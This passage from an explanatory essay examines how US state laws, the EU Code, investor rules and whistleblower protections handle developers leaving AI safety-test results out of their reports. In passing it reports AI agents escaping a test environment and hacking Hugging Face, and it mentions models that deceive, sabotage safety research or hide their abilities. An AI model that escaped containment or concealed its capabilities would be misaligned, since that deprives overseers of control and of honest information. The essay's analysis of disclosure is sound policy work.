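From January the answer in New York will be much the same. It would have been clearer under the version of the RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025, which prohibited developers from knowingly making materially misleading "omissions" as well as statements, according to the National Law Review. The word does not appear in the amended law, which the governor signed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. But the state's new AI office can make rules and may consider further publication requirements, so it could try to make developers list every test they ran.

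From 2028, an auditor in Illinois could discover the three missing tests, because the developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. But the auditor's job is to check compliance with the law, so if the summary was lawful, the auditor would have no duty to mention what it left out. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, although neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the findings.

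In the EU, a developer that left the three biology results out of the Model Report would probably breach the Code if those results mattered to its assessment of systemic risk. If the AI Office formally asked for the results and the developer supplied only the other seven, it could be fined for giving incomplete information. Leaving the same three out of the public summary would probably be allowed, because the summary needs only a high-level description of the results.

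### Enforcement so far

An early dispute over SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity risk, and its framework called for safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The non-profit Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

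OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not shown this ability. It conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation.

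The allegation was therefore about missing safeguards, and OpenAI had explained its reasoning in the system card. But under OpenAI's interpretation, a low autonomy score exempted it from a duty that the law now enforces, so SB 53 can give developers a legal reason to prefer tests on which their models score low. The Midas Project's September complaint that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised is closer to an accusation of selective reporting.

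California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Fifteen states had demanded transparency from OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and Bonta had served a subpoena in September. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. However, unfair competition claims in California can rest on breaches of other statutes.

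In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the state as saying that the true extent of the violations is unknown because of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations.

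OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. It points out that it has published detailed technical and independent reports on the attack. The state still has to prove its allegations, which concern how OpenAI ran its tests more than which scores it published. But if California wins on this point, developers would have to describe test conditions more carefully in a system card.

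Other states, including Florida, have sued OpenAI. The Associated Press counts at least eight states whose suits allege that ChatGPT has harmed children and given adults dangerous advice. At the end of September, an official at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The suits the Associated Press describes are about harm to users, and an investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing. No developer appears to have paid a penalty so far for omitting or misdescribing a safety result.

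### What the White House accord adds

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An outside auditor might find the three missing tests in the invented case, but agreeing to hire an auditor does not commit a company to publishing the auditor's findings.

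A voluntary promise can still have legal effects. US law prohibits companies from deceiving consumers, and the FTC has brought cases against companies that broke public promises about privacy. If a developer told customers that an auditor had checked its models when none had, the agency could bring a similar case. A case against a developer that followed the accord but published little would be harder to bring.

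### What investor-disclosure rules add

Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so it must also follow the rules on what listed companies tell investors. Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, prohibits false statements about material facts. It also prohibits leaving out a material fact if doing so makes a company's other statements misleading. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

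In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of the rule on misleading statements, but a half-truth can. A listed developer that said nothing about its ten tests would probably be safe under that part. It might not be safe if it told investors that the model had done well in safety testing and left out the three bad results. Some US courts have also found it misleading for a company to describe a risk as hypothetical after it has occurred. A developer that warns that its models "could" escape a sandbox could therefore mislead investors if they have already done so.

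These rules are broader than SB 53. They cover any subject that matters to investors, including bias or unreliable answers. Investors can also sue, whereas only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53. To win under Rule 10b-5, investors have to show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly and that they lost money as a result. Investors who bought shares through a faulty offering document do not have to prove intent.

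But these rules protect investors, whose interests can differ from the public's. A test showing that a model can help build a weapon may matter greatly to public safety but hardly affect the share price. A result that forces a developer to cancel a major launch is more likely to be material. Private companies are also subject to Rule 10b-5 when they sell shares, but they generally do not have to publish the regular reports that listed companies file.

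### Employees who know about unpublished tests

A regulator cannot tell from a developer's report which tests are missing, but employees may know. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. In the invented case, someone who had worked on the three missing tests could send the results to the Attorney General if they had good reason to think the report was unlawful.

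An employee dismissed after making such a report would have to show that the report had contributed to the decision. The developer would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to each person who uses it.

SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester would probably qualify, but an engineer who happened to see the results might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The special protection also covers only reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not reports to journalists or outside evaluators. The two former OpenAI employees who believe the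 company dismissed them for how they communicated with evaluators might have no claim under this provision, even if they are right.

Employee reports may reveal that a result is missing and why managers left it out, but the public may not see the reports for years, if ever. They are exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the Attorney General will publish only anonymised, combined information about them each year.

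Illinois will have similar whistleblower protection from January 2027. New York's amended law has no whistleblower section, although the earlier version prohibited retaliation, according to the National Law Review. The EU's general whistleblower directive covers reports of AI Act breaches.

### Objections to the disclosure laws

Critics say developers can comply by producing paperwork. A California State Assembly analysis called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach". Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that the law sets a low floor, because a company can adopt any safety plan it likes as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. A developer can meet this standard with easy tests and a vague framework. It can also weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. As Zhu points out, neither California nor the EU requires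 developers to list each commitment they changed.

The American fines are also small relative to what a developer might gain by staying silent. In the earlier example of a bad result that would cost $100 million to publish, hiding it was financially worthwhile if the chance of exposure was below 20%. A $1 million fine if exposed would lower that threshold only to 19.95%. For a developer with $10 billion in worldwide turnover, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $300 million, which would lower the threshold to about 11%. A state could seek several penalties if it proved several violations, and a lawsuit may damage a company's reputation more than the fine does.

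Others fear that liability will make developers less candid, since lawyers may advise them to say little about a worrying result. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces this risk but does not remove it. The law could reduce the advantage of saying little by requiring every developer to report the same basic facts about each test. Even a developer that reported nothing more would then have to reveal that the worrying result existed.

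Developers may also object that disclosure would expose trade secrets or help attackers. The state laws allow redactions for both reasons. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the original for five years. But these duties apply only to redacted information, so a developer that never mentions a test in its summary does not have to explain the omission.

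xAI has raised objections of this kind against AB 2013, a separate California law on disclosing training data. MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026) reports the state's reply that the law does not require companies to disclose trade secrets and covers only factual and commercial information. A developer could make similar arguments against having to report every safety test, but they would probably be weaker. A competitor could learn a lot from a detailed description of training data, and much less from the name of a test and its score.
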